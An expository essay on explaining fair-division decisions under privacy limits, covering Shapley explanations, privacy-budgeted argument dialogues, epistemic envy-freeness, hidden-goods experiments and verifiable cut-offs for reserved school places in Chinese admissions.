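The results can still look unfair. In the "glove game", one person owns a right glove and two others each own a left glove. A pair is worth $12 and a single glove is worth nothing. The owner of the right glove completes a pair if he joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders, so he gets $8. Each owner of a left glove completes a pair in only one order and gets $2.

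Their program, X-SHAP, breaks this into smaller situations with an obvious fair split. In one, the right glove and the first left glove earn $12 and the other left glove adds nothing, so the split is $6, $6 and $0. In another, the two left gloves swap roles, and the split is $6, $0 and $6. These splits add up to $24, but the group earned only $12. A last situation takes back the extra $12, $4 from each person, leaving $8, $2 and $2.

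The researchers asked 630 people to rate how fair such splits were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person rated the splits in two of six games, with a different type of explanation each time. Splits explained with X-SHAP averaged 5.32, and in all six games they were rated higher than splits with rival explanations or none. In an earlier test with very simple games, obviously fair splits scored about 5.8 and reversed ones 2.5 or less. X-SHAP's written explanations seem to have added little, because showing the smaller situations without any text did about as well. Ratings were somewhat lower for games that required negative amounts, like the $12 taken back above. Nizri and colleagues prove that the glove game can't avoid negative amounts.

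X-SHAP explains decisions using principles, but it uses a lot of data about other people. Participants saw what every person could earn alone and what every pair could earn together. With many people, the explanation could also include hundreds of situations, so the researchers suggest showing each person only those in which she gets a non-zero share.

For one of the left-glove owners, this would hide the situation in which the other two earn $12 without her, which is why her share is so small. But she could still work it out. She would see one situation worth $12 and one worth minus $12, which cancel out, and she knows the group earned $12, so the hidden part must be worth $12. In a larger group, the same subtraction would give her only what all the others could earn together without her, which is less revealing.

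### Whether satisfaction is the right aim

For a shared taxi, there is a fairly good case for choosing explanations that satisfy passengers. The stakes are low, few people would want to audit the route, and a ride service works better when more people use it. Kraus and colleagues also assume that the program makes only true statements, and they list concealing information among the ethical problems.

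But we can't tell from a satisfaction rating whether a decision was good or was bad with a pleasing explanation. Passengers were happier with AXIS's selection than with all the facts. Employees liked a vague remark about Thursday that they couldn't check. Nizri and colleagues used only Shapley splits in their main experiment, so we don't know whether a similar explanation would also make people accept an unfair split, which would be very useful to test.

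In their survey, Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues also list understanding and checking among the purposes of an explanation. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the reasons for a decision, from a justification, which defends it by appealing to a social norm such as envy-freeness.

A justification can be true and still leave out what is wrong with a decision. The survey gives the example of three housemates who owe $3 in rent. Each values a different room at $3 and the other rooms at nothing. One solution gives each housemate the room they value, but charges the first the whole $3 and the others nothing. This is envy-free, because the first housemate would gain nothing by swapping her room for a free one that is worthless to her. She could be told, accurately, that nobody envies anybody and still have good reason to feel cheated.

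It would be better to require first that an explanation give the real reason and let the person check as much of it as privacy allows. Satisfaction could then be the basis for choosing among explanations that meet both requirements. The two travel times would meet them for Bob, and the 54 percent would meet them for the passenger who paid $7.53. This order matters more when the stakes are higher. If the hardship fund had refused Ines by mistake, a very satisfying letter would harm her by leading her to stop asking questions.

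### Two passengers and one seat

In the examples so far, a company decides what to disclose about Alice. In *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), the people in the dispute, or software agents acting for them, make that choice.

Cadence is standing on a bus and asks Belle for her priority seat. Both accept that an older person has a better claim and that a more serious health condition outweighs age. To use an argument, a person has to disclose the fact behind it. Belle says she is 60. Cadence knows her own age, so she can tell whether she is older without saying anything. She can then disclose her age, if that helps her, or move on to her health.

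Each disclosure uses up part of a person's privacy budget, which she may not exceed. (The ε of differential privacy is also called a privacy budget, but it works differently, because here each disclosed fact is fully revealed.) A dispute can end because the loser has no arguments left, in which case she accepts the result. It can also end because she has a good argument but making it would exceed her budget. She then gives up the seat without being convinced, and the two "agree to disagree".

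The paper measures these failures with two kinds of fairness loss. Let φ be the actual winner and ω the person who would win if both knew everything. Let ωₚ be the person who ought to win in the eyes of one participant, who knows everything about herself but only what the other has disclosed. Then:

- objective loss = 0 if φ = ω, and 1 otherwise
- subjective loss = 0 if φ = ωₚ, and 1 otherwise

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that disclosing one's age uses 3 points and disclosing a health condition uses 10. Cadence is 45 and has a heart condition. With a budget of 8 points each, Belle gives her age, and Cadence can't claim to be older and doesn't have enough points to disclose her heart condition. Belle keeps the seat. Whether that is the right result depends on Belle's health, which she never had to discuss. The table compares two possibilities for her health and also shows the results with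 a budget of 13 points.

| | Belle is healthy | Belle has an even more serious condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who should have the seat | Cadence | Belle |
| Budget of 8 | Belle keeps it. Objective loss 1, Cadence's subjective loss 1 | Belle keeps it. Objective loss 0, Cadence's subjective loss 1 |
| Budget of 13 | Cadence gets it. Both losses 0 | Belle keeps it. Both losses 0 |

With the smaller budget, Cadence hears the same words in both cases and can't tell whether she has lost a seat she deserved. With the larger one, she always gets a convincing answer, but she has to tell a stranger about her heart, and Belle, if she is ill, has to disclose her condition too. Raymond and colleagues prove that both losses are zero if everyone's budget allows them to disclose everything and everyone accepts the result that full information supports. This guarantee is weak because it requires giving up privacy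 altogether.

The model also assumes that nobody lies. Cadence can compare Belle's stated age with her own, but she can't check that Belle is really 60.

It would not transfer easily to the hardship fund. Belle answers Cadence because she would otherwise lose the seat. Tomas already has his grant, so he would have no reason to give up any privacy to convince Ines unless the fund made the grant depend on it. That condition would pressure poor people to disclose their finances to each other.

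### Which facts to disclose first

Raymond and colleagues simulated disputes among groups of 50 software agents. They generated the rules at random, with 50 arguments, about 400 cases of one argument defeating another, and privacy costs between 1 and 20. They ran 1,900 trials with budgets from 0 to 59 and compared four strategies for choosing the next argument:

- pick one at random
- pick the cheapest
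- pick the one that defeats the most other arguments ("offensive")
- pick the one that the fewest other arguments can defeat ("defensive")

With budgets near zero, every strategy did badly because the agents could disclose almost nothing. With large budgets, subjective loss fell to zero for every strategy. In between, the defensive strategy had the lowest losses of both kinds at a given budget, because an argument that few others can defeat is more likely to settle the dispute without further disclosure. Objective loss did not reach zero even with large budgets, mainly because, when each side had an argument that the other couldn't defeat, the benchmark favoured whoever already held the resource.

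A second simulation had 16 speedboats heading towards each other in two groups and arguing about who should give way. More sensitive facts took longer to clear for release, so using them left the boats less room to turn. This time the researchers scored sensitivity by hand, from 0 for the general category of boat to 20 for a spy on board, and the stronger arguments tended to score higher.

Starting with the argument that used the least of a boat's disclosure budget was the worst strategy on every measure. For example, disclosing a fire on board uses 10 units and defeats nearly every other argument. A boat that first discloses that it is on a task, which uses 3 units, and then has to disclose the fire anyway has used 13. The offensive and defensive strategies almost eliminated subjective unfairness with a budget of 30 units per boat.

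This suggests that an organisation should be careful about starting with the least sensitive fact. If that fact doesn't settle the question, the person will ask again, and the organisation may end up disclosing a more sensitive one as well. But these were simulations that used invented values for how sensitive each fact is, and people would probably disagree about what value to give a health condition.

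People may also be harder to convince than the agents in these simulations, which always accept a better argument. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023) tested a related dialogue in which a machine exchanges arguments with a simulated human. The machine resolved significantly fewer disagreements as the simulated human's confirmation bias increased. A real person in Cadence's place might stay unconvinced even after Belle had disclosed everything.

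Later work on argument between software agents has gone in other directions. In *PACCART* (2023), agents argue on behalf of users who disagree about privacy itself, and an agent can sometimes forfeit. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) also measures fairness in dialogues, but by how evenly the competing arguments stay above a threshold of credibility as the dialogue goes on. The arguers' private data play no part in this measure.

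## Dividing goods when nobody sees what the others received

Belle could keep her seat only by telling Cadence her age. An organisation that divides several goods, such as heirlooms or office equipment, can instead promise everyone a share of a certain size, and each person can compare the promise with what she got. Aziz, Bouveret and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge, Fairness, and Social Constraints*, a 2018 conference paper, point out that a person must know the other shares to judge whether anyone has one she prefers, but can check some other guarantees by knowing only her own.

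### Three people and six goods

*Hide, Not Seek* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three people, say Nadia, Omar and Petra, divide six goods. They value the goods differently, and the value each person places on a bundle is the sum of the values they place on the goods in it.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | Good 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
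| Nadia | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Omar | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Petra | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |

In one possible division, Nadia gets goods 1 and 2, Omar gets 3 and 4, and Petra gets 5 and 6. Nadia's bundle is worth 4 to her. Whether that is enough depends on which fair-share guarantee the organisation gave her.

A person's **proportional share** is the value they place on all the goods together, divided by the number of people. For Nadia this is 14/3, or about 4.67, so her bundle is worth less to her than her proportional share.

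The **maximin share** is what she could secure if she sorted the goods into three bundles herself, knowing that she would get the worst one. She would make the worst bundle as good as possible:

maximin share = max over all divisions of (the value of the worst bundle in that division)

Nadia could divide the goods into three bundles: 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 1 and 2. She values these at 5, 5 and 4. She can't do better, because three bundles worth at least 5 each would total at least 15, and she values all six goods at only 14. Her maximin share is therefore 4, which is exactly what the bundle she received is worth to her.

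For either check, Nadia needs only the list of goods, the number of people and her own valuations. Calculating the proportional share takes one division. Calculating the maximin share means searching through the ways of sorting six goods into three bundles. There are at most 729, so a computer could do it instantly. She has to trust that the list is complete, because a valuable seventh good would raise both thresholds.

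Nadia's check also covers only her own share. Omar's bundle is worth 2 to him, and his maximin share is 4. Petra's is worth 4 to her, and her maximin share is 5. If the organisation had promised everyone a maximin share, Nadia's check would pass even though the promise was broken for the other two. But Omar and Petra can run the same check and complain. If everyone checks, each person who received less than their maximin share will find out without seeing anyone else's goods.

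The organisation should be careful about what it promises, because sometimes no division gives everyone a proportional share and, more rarely, none gives everyone a maximin share. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) discusses a weaker promise that an organisation can always keep, called proportionality up to one good. Under this promise, each person either has her proportional share or would reach it with one more good. Nadia's share meets this standard, since even good 4 would take her from 4 to 5.

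These guarantees wouldn't help Ines much. With three grants and five applicants, her proportional share is three-fifths of a grant, which the fund can't give her. Her maximin share is zero, because if she sorted three grants into five bundles, at least one would be empty. One grant would take her above her proportional share, so the fund also meets the guarantee that she be at most one good short of that. She could confirm that the fund had met two of the three guarantees and still have no grant. Fair-share guarantees are nearly useless for yes-or-no decisions, though they help when each person can expect several goods.

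### The envy Nadia can work out

Nadia values everything at 14 and her own bundle at 4, so the other two people hold goods worth 10 to her. However they divided those goods, at least one of them has a bundle worth 5 or more. She can therefore deduce that she would prefer somebody else's share, although nobody has shown her one. (In fact she would prefer either.)

A person who gets less than her proportional share, by her own valuations, can tell that she has reason to envy someone without seeing what the others received. The others hold, on average, more than a proportional share by her valuations, so at least one of them must have more than she has. An organisation that keeps the shares secret can still hide whom she envies, unless there are only two people, in which case she knows the other person has everything she didn't get.

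Nadia can make the same deduction even when she receives a proportional share. Suppose three people divide three goods that she values at 5, 4 and 3, and she gets the one worth 4. That is exactly a third of 12, but somebody else must have the good worth 5. The min-max share is a higher threshold meant to catch cases like this. It is the lowest value, by her own valuation, that the best bundle can have when the goods are divided into one bundle per person. Here it is 5, as it is in the example with six goods.

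Aziz and colleagues arrange these guarantees in a chain, in which each one implies the next:

envy-freeness ⇒ epistemic envy-freeness ⇒ min-max share ⇒ proportional share ⇒ maximin share

Nadia meets the last and fails the one before it, so she fails all the others too.

### When envy is possible but not certain

Epistemic envy-freeness is the strongest guarantee in the chain that a person can check alone. An allocation meets it if, for each person, the remaining goods could be divided among the others so that she would not prefer anyone's bundle to her own. The actual division may be different.

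In the paper's example, three reviewers, Ann, Bob and Chloe, divide four conference papers. Ann and Bob value the papers at 10, 6, 6 and 1, and Chloe values them at 1, 6, 6 and 10. No division is envy-free. Ann and Bob have the same tastes, so neither envies the other only if their bundles are worth the same. Each could get one of the papers worth 6, or both could get nothing, but either way they would envy Chloe, who would have the rest.

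Suppose Ann gets paper 1, Bob gets papers 2 and 3, and Chloe gets paper 4. Paper 1 is worth 10 to Ann, papers 2 and 3 are worth 6 each, and paper 4 is worth 1. She would rather have Bob's share, which is worth 12 to her, but she doesn't know who got which of the other papers. Bob and Chloe might have got one of the 6s each, and then she would prefer her own paper, whichever of them also got paper 4. So she can't conclude that she envies anyone.

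The web page *Epistemic fairness* uses the word "certificate" for an imagined division that would satisfy a person, and different people can have different certificates. Ann's could give paper 2 to Bob and papers 3 and 4 to Chloe. Chloe's could give papers 1 and 2 to Ann and paper 3 to Bob. If the organisers put these in their letters, they would have to say clearly that the divisions were invented. Otherwise Ann and Chloe could compare letters and find that the divisions contradicted each other and that neither was true.

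The guarantee can also fail when people tell each other what they received. If Bob mentions that he has papers 2 and 3, Ann learns that she prefers his share. To allow for this, Aziz and colleagues add a network that records who knows whose bundle. A person must not envy anyone whose bundle she knows, and must be able to imagine a division of the remaining goods among the other people that would leave her without envy. The more people know, the harder this is to achieve. Someone who knows every bundle except one can work out the last by subtraction, so for her the requirement is the same as full envy-freeness. In a group of three, this happens as soon as she learns one other person's bundle.

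Ann might also guess who received what without talking to anyone. If she knew that Chloe was keen on paper 4, she would suspect that Bob had the other two. The guarantee assumes that she reasons only from her own valuations and the list of papers.

Nadia's bundle fails this test but passes a weaker one. She passes if the remaining goods can be divided so that she would stop envying any other bundle if it lost any one of its goods. The actual division already meets this condition, because Omar's bundle is worth 5 to her and without good 4 would be worth 4, the same as hers. *Existence and Computation of Epistemic EFX Allocations*, Rudolph's talk on work by Caragiannis and colleagues, lists the result that anyone with a maximin share passes the weaker test.

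### Hiding a few goods from everyone

Researchers often relax envy-freeness in a way that assumes everyone can see what the others received. A division is *envy-free up to one good* if, whenever one person envies another, removing one good from the envied bundle would end the envy. Such a division always exists. But different people may need to imagine removing different goods, and in the worst case these include every good.

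*Fair Division through Information Withholding* (2019) proposes to hide goods instead. A division is *envy-free up to k hidden goods* if the organisation can keep secret who received some set *S* of at most *k* goods, and nobody then prefers what she can see of another bundle to her own:

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_h without S) for every pair of people i and h

Here *A_i* is person *i*'s bundle and *v_i* measures how much she values it. If *k* is zero, this is ordinary envy-freeness. If *k* covers all the goods, any division qualifies, so the guarantee is meaningful only when *k* is small. The guarantee is attractive because *k* measures how much the organisation has to withhold, and because everyone sees the same disclosed goods, whereas Ann and Chloe had separate certificates.

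In Nadia's case, the organisation could hide who has goods 2, 3 and 5. She would then see only good 4 in Omar's bundle and good 6 in Petra's, which are worth 1 and 4 to her. Neither is worth more to her than her own bundle, which she values at 4. Omar and Petra would also see nothing they preferred to their own bundles.

But Nadia has the list of goods, so she knows that the other two people must have goods 3 and 5, which are worth 5 to her in total. Those goods could be split between them in four ways, and in all four somebody has a bundle worth at least 5 to her. She can therefore calculate that she envies someone, even though she can't see what the others received.

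It could also hide a poor decision. If Nadia got goods 3 and 6, Omar got 2 and 5, and Petra got 1 and 4, they would value their bundles at 8, 8 and 7, and nobody would envy anyone. Nadia can't discover this division by herself, because it depends on what Omar and Petra want. The paper uses the worse division only to illustrate a definition.

### Fair division under differential privacy

A published division can reveal what people asked for, even if nobody publishes their valuations. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022), in *Differentially Private Fair Division*, ask how fair a division can be if it must also satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. If the organisation announced a fixed division before asking what people wanted, the division would be perfectly private, but someone could end up with only goods she doesn't want.

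The number *c* measures unfairness. It counts the goods a person has to imagine removing from a bundle she envies, or adding to her own to reach her proportional share. The results depend on what the privacy limit protects. For *m* goods and *n* people, at a fixed and fairly strict level of privacy, they are roughly as follows.

| What is protected | Envy-free up to *c* goods | Proportional up to *c* goods |
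|---|---|---|
| All of a person's valuations | *c* must grow at least like √((m/n) log n) | *c* must grow at least like √(m/n) |
| Her value for one good | *c* like n log m is achievable | *c* like log m is achievable |

The first row holds because strong privacy prevents the program from responding to any one person. Suppose everyone values every good at zero. Whatever the program does, somebody gets no more than an equal share of the goods by number, so at least one person, say Nadia, has a probability of at least 1/*n* of being in that position. Now suppose only Nadia's values change, and a coin toss decides whether she wants each good. Her bundle may well contain too few of the goods she wants by chance, and the shortfall is typically around the square root of the bundle's size. The program can't correct this without breaking the privacy limit.

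This result describes growth and gives little information about small cases. In the proof for the proportional share, *c* is 0.01 times √(m/n), rounded down, so it reaches one good only when there are at least 10,000 goods per person.

The second row is more encouraging, but the protection weakens as the number of goods, *m*, grows. A program that protects each single value at level ε protects all of a person's valuations together only at level *m*ε. With ε at 0.1 and six goods, a person's valuations could make a result e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely, which is still useful protection. With 100 goods the factor is e^10, about 22,000, which is almost no protection. The programs also place the goods in a line and give each person an unbroken stretch, which suits time slots or offices along a corridor better than heirlooms. Whether *c* could stay constant without that restriction is an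 open question.

These limits apply when an organisation publishes the whole division. An organisation that tells each person only her own bundle could aim for the weaker joint version of privacy that Jacobsen and Kohli used for grants, but even this version needs several copies of each item, which heirlooms don't have.

### Pirates with hidden treasure

Two experiments tested how people react when they can't see everything the others received. In the first, from *Hide, Not Seek*, 360 online workers played pirates whose captain had divided some treasure. They saw a dollar value for every good and chose, in each of twelve questions, whether to keep their own bundle or swap it for another pirate's. They earned a 50-cent bonus if their final bundles were worth at least $2,000 in total. The researchers treated a wish to swap as a sign of envy.

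There were three groups of 120. Two saw all the bundles, in divisions that were envy-free up to one good. In the "strong" group, removing the same good from a bundle would satisfy everyone who envied it, while in the other, different people needed different goods removed. The third group saw divisions that were envy-free with zero, one or two goods hidden. The table shows the third group's swap rate divided by the rate in each of the other two.

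| | Relative to the strong group | Relative to the other full-information group |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Another pirate had the best bundle | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The participant had the best bundle | 4.54 | 0.51 (not significant) |

The top row is weak evidence for Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion that withholding information makes a division seem fairer. At least three of the twelve questions in the hidden-goods group had nothing hidden and no envy, so there was no reason to swap. Even the questions with hidden goods used different divisions from those the other groups saw. A cleaner test would show people the same division, once with some goods hidden and once with all of them visible.

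The middle row is better evidence because it leaves out the envy-free divisions. When another pirate had a better bundle, people with hidden goods swapped only about a third as often, even though they lost money by keeping their own. People in the strong full-information group were 50 times as likely to swap when another bundle was best as when their own was, compared with less than four times for people with hidden goods. So hiding the goods made people's choices a much poorer guide to whether they had reason for envy.

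In the bottom row, the pattern reverses in the comparison with the strong group, where people could see that they had the best bundle and almost never gave it up. Hidden goods can't fully explain this, because the multiple was about as high (4.43) for questions without them. Recruitment may be part of the reason, since less careful participants would make more pointless swaps. Everyone in the strong group had an approval rate of at least 95 percent on earlier tasks, but the researchers accepted rates as low as 80 percent for most of the other full-information group and some of the hidden-goods group.

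The researchers also kept people from making the deduction that Nadia can make, by telling them in the instructions that missing goods might be in another pirate's chest or lost at sea. In fact the pirates held all of the goods. Someone who thinks a missing diamond is at the bottom of the sea has less reason to envy the other pirates. An organisation dividing an estate couldn't honestly tell people that the items they didn't receive might be lost.

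### Pirates who see every chest

The second experiment, which Hosseini and colleagues published in 2025, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It had 150 participants in five groups of 30, and each participant answered ten questions about four pirates sharing ten goods. Some groups said whether they found their share acceptable. Others could swap it, as before, and the researchers assumed that participants who kept their share judged it fair. Everyone received one dollar whatever they chose.

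| What participants saw | What they decided | Judged their share fair |
|---|---|---|
| Their own bundle | Is it acceptable? | 69% |
| All bundles | Is it acceptable? | 81% |
| All bundles | Keep or swap? | 34% |
| All bundles and how the others valued them | Is it acceptable? | 65% |
| All bundles and how the others valued them | Keep or swap? | 28% |

People who saw every bundle accepted their own significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than people who saw only their own (81 versus 69 percent). The researchers suggest that epistemic envy-freeness might therefore seem less fair than other relaxations of envy-freeness.

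That conclusion is doubtful, because the two groups didn't judge the same shares. A fifth of the first group's questions had a deliberately small bundle, worth less than the maximin share, and another fifth had a large one, worth at least half of everything. The other group, which saw everything, got envy-free and nearly envy-free divisions instead. The test statistics in the paper imply that people accepted only about 13 percent of the small bundles. Without those, the first group's acceptance rate would have been about 83 percent, slightly above the other group's 81 percent. The paper found no significant difference between the groups for the three kinds of division that both judged.

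The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first, hidden goods made people less willing to swap. Swapping was a gamble, and one participant called keeping their own bundle the "safest bet". The second experiment had no group that could swap after seeing only its own bundle, so it can't test the same effect. It does show that responses depend heavily on what people are asked. People can think their share is fair and still take a better one when offered it. With identical information, 81 percent found their share acceptable but only 34 percent chose to keep it.

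The first group's answers suggest that many people would accept a guaranteed fair share without seeing anyone else's. The participants, who knew the total value of the goods and that there were four pirates, accepted 85 percent of the bundles that were worth a proportional share. By the same calculation from the test statistics, they accepted about 77 percent of those that reached only the maximin share, even though they could have worked out, like Nadia, that somebody had a better bundle. Acceptance fell sharply below the maximin share. The question is far from settled, because only 30 people took part, playing pirates for a fixed dollar.

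Telling participants how the other pirates valued the bundles also brought little benefit. Acceptance fell from 81 to 65 percent. Participants did become somewhat less selfish, taking 72 percent of the chances to gain at another pirate's expense, compared with 85 percent when they didn't know the others' valuations.

### Whether hiding envy can justify a division

An organisation can have a good reason to keep the shares secret. For example, the shares of an estate that Nadia, Omar and Petra receive may reveal something about their relationships with the person who died. If the organisation keeps all shares secret as a fixed rule, it can use a fair-share guarantee to give a true and checkable explanation without disclosing them.

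Envy-freeness up to *k* hidden goods works differently, because the organisation hides goods that would make somebody envious if seen. These goods may not be sensitive, and a sensitive good that causes no envy stays visible. The method therefore withholds exactly the facts on which a person could base a complaint. Nobody *sees* a better bundle than their own, but using this to defend the division is circular, because the organisation chose what people would see.

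A defender could argue that hiding what others received spares people the harm of envy, which is plausible for a box of souvenirs. The argument is less convincing when a person could use the information, for example to ask for a different division. The pirates who kept inferior bundles show what she could lose. In *The Fairness Fair*, Hosseini suggests that people may treat what they can see as everything there is, a habit that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. If that is why hiding works, it encourages people to make a mistake.

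Epistemic envy-freeness falls between the two. Ann can check that her bundle might be the best, which she could not conclude from the maximin share alone. But the organisers know that she would prefer Bob's, so writing to her that "you have no reason to think that you envy anyone" would be accurate but misleading.

Hosseini also raises the idea of letting each person inspect a few bundles at random, which would at least stop the organisation from choosing what to hide. But if there are 50 people and someone would prefer exactly one of the other 49 bundles to her own, inspecting five gives her only about a 10 percent chance of finding it. The five people whose bundles she inspects also lose their privacy completely.

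A better letter to Nadia would say: "By your own figures, your goods are worth 4. We promised you at least 4, which is the most you could guarantee yourself if you divided the goods into bundles and received the worst one. You may well prefer somebody else's share." The last sentence tells her nothing about Omar and Petra that she couldn't work out herself, and including it keeps her from suspecting that the organisation hoped she wouldn't notice.

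### Explaining the division or letting people change it

An honest explanation may not make a division feel fairer. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied divisions from Spliddit, a website that offers fair ways to split goods, rent and chores. According to Hosseini and colleagues' summary of the study, explaining the procedure and the outcome did not significantly improve how fair people thought a division was. Letting people change the division did, whether they made the changes alone or in a group discussion.

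One possible reason is that people correct for things the program had no information about, such as a friend's greater need. Hosseini and colleagues raise another, the "IKEA effect", which is the tendency to value a product more after helping to make it. In that case, people could like a division more even though it was no better.

Protecting privacy is also harder when giving people control than when giving them an explanation. Nadia can check her maximin share by herself, but to trade good 1 for good 3, she has to find out who has good 3 and whether that person would agree. The organisation could pass on her offer without naming anyone. If Omar accepted, each would still learn something about what the other wanted, and in a group of three, Nadia could probably guess whom she had traded with.

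## School places reserved for disadvantaged pupils: explanation by cut-off score

Nadia could check her bundle because the organisation had promised her a minimum value. An authority cannot promise every pupil a place at a popular school, but it can publish the cut-off for each kind of place, which is the lowest score among the pupils admitted to it. As in the hardship fund, a cut-off is one person's score, but it reveals very little about any pupil when hundreds hold the same kind of place.

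Cut-offs are harder to use when a school has several kinds of place. *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions* (Hu and Zhang, 2025, revised 2026) studies cities with this problem. Chinese pupils compete for high schools through an exam at the end of middle school, and 50 to 60 percent of them get in. Most cities require the most sought-after high schools to reserve half or more of their seats for pupils from particular middle schools, typically in proportion to each middle school's size. A pupil competes for these reserved seats only against her own schoolmates, while the remaining seats are open to everyone. The fairness objective is to give pupils from weaker and rural middle schools a realistic chance of a good high school.

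### What a refused pupil can check

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Lan attends middle school M and scores 560. She lists three high schools in order of preference, and the city publishes their cut-offs.

| Lan's list | Cut-off for open seats | Cut-off for seats reserved for M |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Riverside | 590 | 572 |
| 2. Hilltop | 575 | 555 |
| 3. Station Road | 540 | 520 |

A school is within her reach if her score meets at least one of its two cut-offs:

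Lan's score ≥ min(cut-off for M's reserved seats, open cut-off)

Her score doesn't meet Riverside's cut-off, but it does meet the cut-off for Hilltop's reserved seats, so the city should have sent her to Hilltop. If it sent her to Station Road, she can prove that something went wrong using only her own score, her list and the published figures.

Hu and Zhang prove that the whole result is *stable* if and only if every pupil's check comes out right. Stability means that no pupil has to attend a school she finds unacceptable, and that no school she would prefer has an empty seat she could have taken. It also means that no school she would prefer gave an open seat, or a seat reserved for her own middle school, to someone with a lower score. Stability is a fairness objective about pairs of pupils, but the pupils can confirm it without comparing themselves with each other, which Nadia could not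 do with envy-freeness.

However, the pupils who got in have to check too. If Riverside had admitted a pupil from M with a score of 550 and still published a cut-off of 572, Lan's check would pass. Only the check by the pupil with 550 would fail, and that pupil has no reason to complain.

### Deferred acceptance

The procedure behind these results is usually deferred acceptance, which works as follows.

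1. Each pupil applies to the first school on her list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-scoring applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on her list. The school compares her with the pupils it has kept and may now reject one of them instead.
4. The procedure stops when every pupil either has a provisional place or has run out of schools.

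A full school replaces a pupil only with a higher-scoring one, so the score needed to get in can rise but never fall. If Riverside rejected Lan in the first round, it would also have rejected her in the last. A single cut-off score published at the end can therefore explain the rejections in every round.

Deferred acceptance is also *strategy-proof*, meaning that a pupil can't get a better school by submitting a false list. This makes Lan's check more meaningful, because if she had left Riverside off her list for tactical reasons, she could have confirmed only that the city followed the list she submitted.

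Of 35 major cities in 2023, 23 used two separate rounds to assign reserved and open seats, each with its own list of preferences. Eighteen of these filled the reserved seats first, then offered any left over together with the open seats in the second round. The other five started with the open seats, which can leave reserved seats empty. A pupil in a two-round city always knows which kind of seat she has because she knows which round she got it in.

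The remaining 12 cities used one list and one round. Pupils then don't have to guess which round is better for them, but the city needs a rule for labelling a pupil who qualifies for both kinds of seat.

### A reserved seat between two open ones

Imagine a high school with one open seat, one seat reserved for pupils from middle school M and one for pupils from middle school N. Three pupils apply. The pupils who score 95 and 85 come from middle school L, which has no reserved seats, and the pupil who scores 90 comes from M. Nobody applies from N.

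A common rule fills the open seats first, then the reserved seats, and then opens any reserved seats that nobody claimed to all applicants. Under this rule, the applicant who scored 95 gets the open seat, and the applicant who scored 90 gets the seat reserved for M. Nobody claims the seat reserved for N, so it becomes open and goes to the applicant who scored 85. The school publishes a cut-off of 85 for open seats and 90 for M.

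The pupil from M now sees that she beat the open cut-off by five points but holds a reserved seat. She can confirm that she belongs in the school, but the "reserved" label looks wrong. According to Hu and Zhang, such results often make pupils think the city has misallocated its reserved seats, which is awkward for a policy that is supposed to look free of corruption.

They look for rules under which a pupil can work out her own label from the cut-offs, and they consider two simple instructions. Under *reserve-first* checking, she has a reserved seat if she meets the reserved cut-off, and otherwise an open one. Under *open-first* checking, she has an open seat if she meets the open cut-off, and otherwise a reserved one. Each instruction has a matching rule for the school:

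- The **reserve-first rule** gives each middle school's reserved seats to its highest-scoring applicants. All other seats, including unclaimed reserved ones, go to the highest scorers who remain.
- The **open-first rule** begins by treating every seat as open. A pupil who misses out can then claim a seat reserved for her middle school, and the school takes an open seat away from the lowest scorer to make room. That pupil can claim a reserved seat in turn, if her own middle school has one.

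Here is how the rules label the same three pupils.

| | Common rule | Reserve-first rule | Open-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, from L | Open | Open | Open |
| 90, from M | Reserved | Reserved | Open |
| 85, from L | Open | Open | Open |
| Open cut-off | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Cut-off for M | 90 | 90 | 0 (seat unclaimed) |

In this case the common rule gives the same labels as the reserve-first rule, so telling pupils to check the reserved cut-off first would clear up the confusion. That doesn't always work. Suppose the pupil with 95 also came from M. The common rule would still give her an open seat and the pupil with 90 a reserved one, with the same cut-offs. Both pupils from M would then meet both cut-offs but hold different kinds of seat, so no instruction about which cut-off to check first could be right for both. The reserve-first rule would give the reserved seat to the pupil with 95,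 and the open-first rule would label all three seats open.

The choice of rule can also change who gets in. If a fourth pupil, from M with a score of 80, joins the original three, the common rule and the reserve-first rule both refuse her. The open-first rule gives her M's reserved seat, because the pupil with 90 gets an open seat, and refuses the pupil from L with 85. The open cut-off is 90 and the cut-off for M is 80, so the refused pupil can confirm that 85 was too low for an open seat and that L has no reserved seats. Cut-offs explain either result equally well, but they don't show which of the two pupils deserved the place.

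### Why only two rules pass

Hu and Zhang's first theorem is that, for a single school, reserve-first checking gives the right label for every possible group of applicants only if the school uses the reserve-first rule. Open-first checking does so only if the school admits exactly the pupils the open-first rule would admit, and puts those above some line in open seats and those below it in reserved ones.

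The reserve-first half follows from the instruction, which leaves the school no choice about how to fill the seats. Everyone from M who meets M's cut-off must hold a reserved seat, so the reserved seats must go to M's highest scorers. If a reserved seat stayed empty, M's cut-off would be zero, and any pupil from M in an open seat would meet it and should have had a reserved seat instead. The reserved seats must therefore fill before any pupil from M takes an open seat. The remaining seats must go to the highest scorers left, or a refused pupil could point to someone in an open seat with a lower score.

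Open-first checking leaves the school a little choice about where to draw the line between open and reserved seats. In one of the paper's examples, ten pupils apply for eight seats, five of them reserved. The school could label two, three or four of the admitted pupils as reserved and still admit the same eight. Lowering the line moves a pupil from a reserved seat to an open one. If another pupil from her middle school had been refused, that pupil could claim the reserved seat she left, but the admitting school is already full. So the line can only move past pupils from middle schools that had nobody refused, and those pupils get in either way. Under the open-first rule, the school draws the line as low as possible, so it labels the fewest pupils as reserved.

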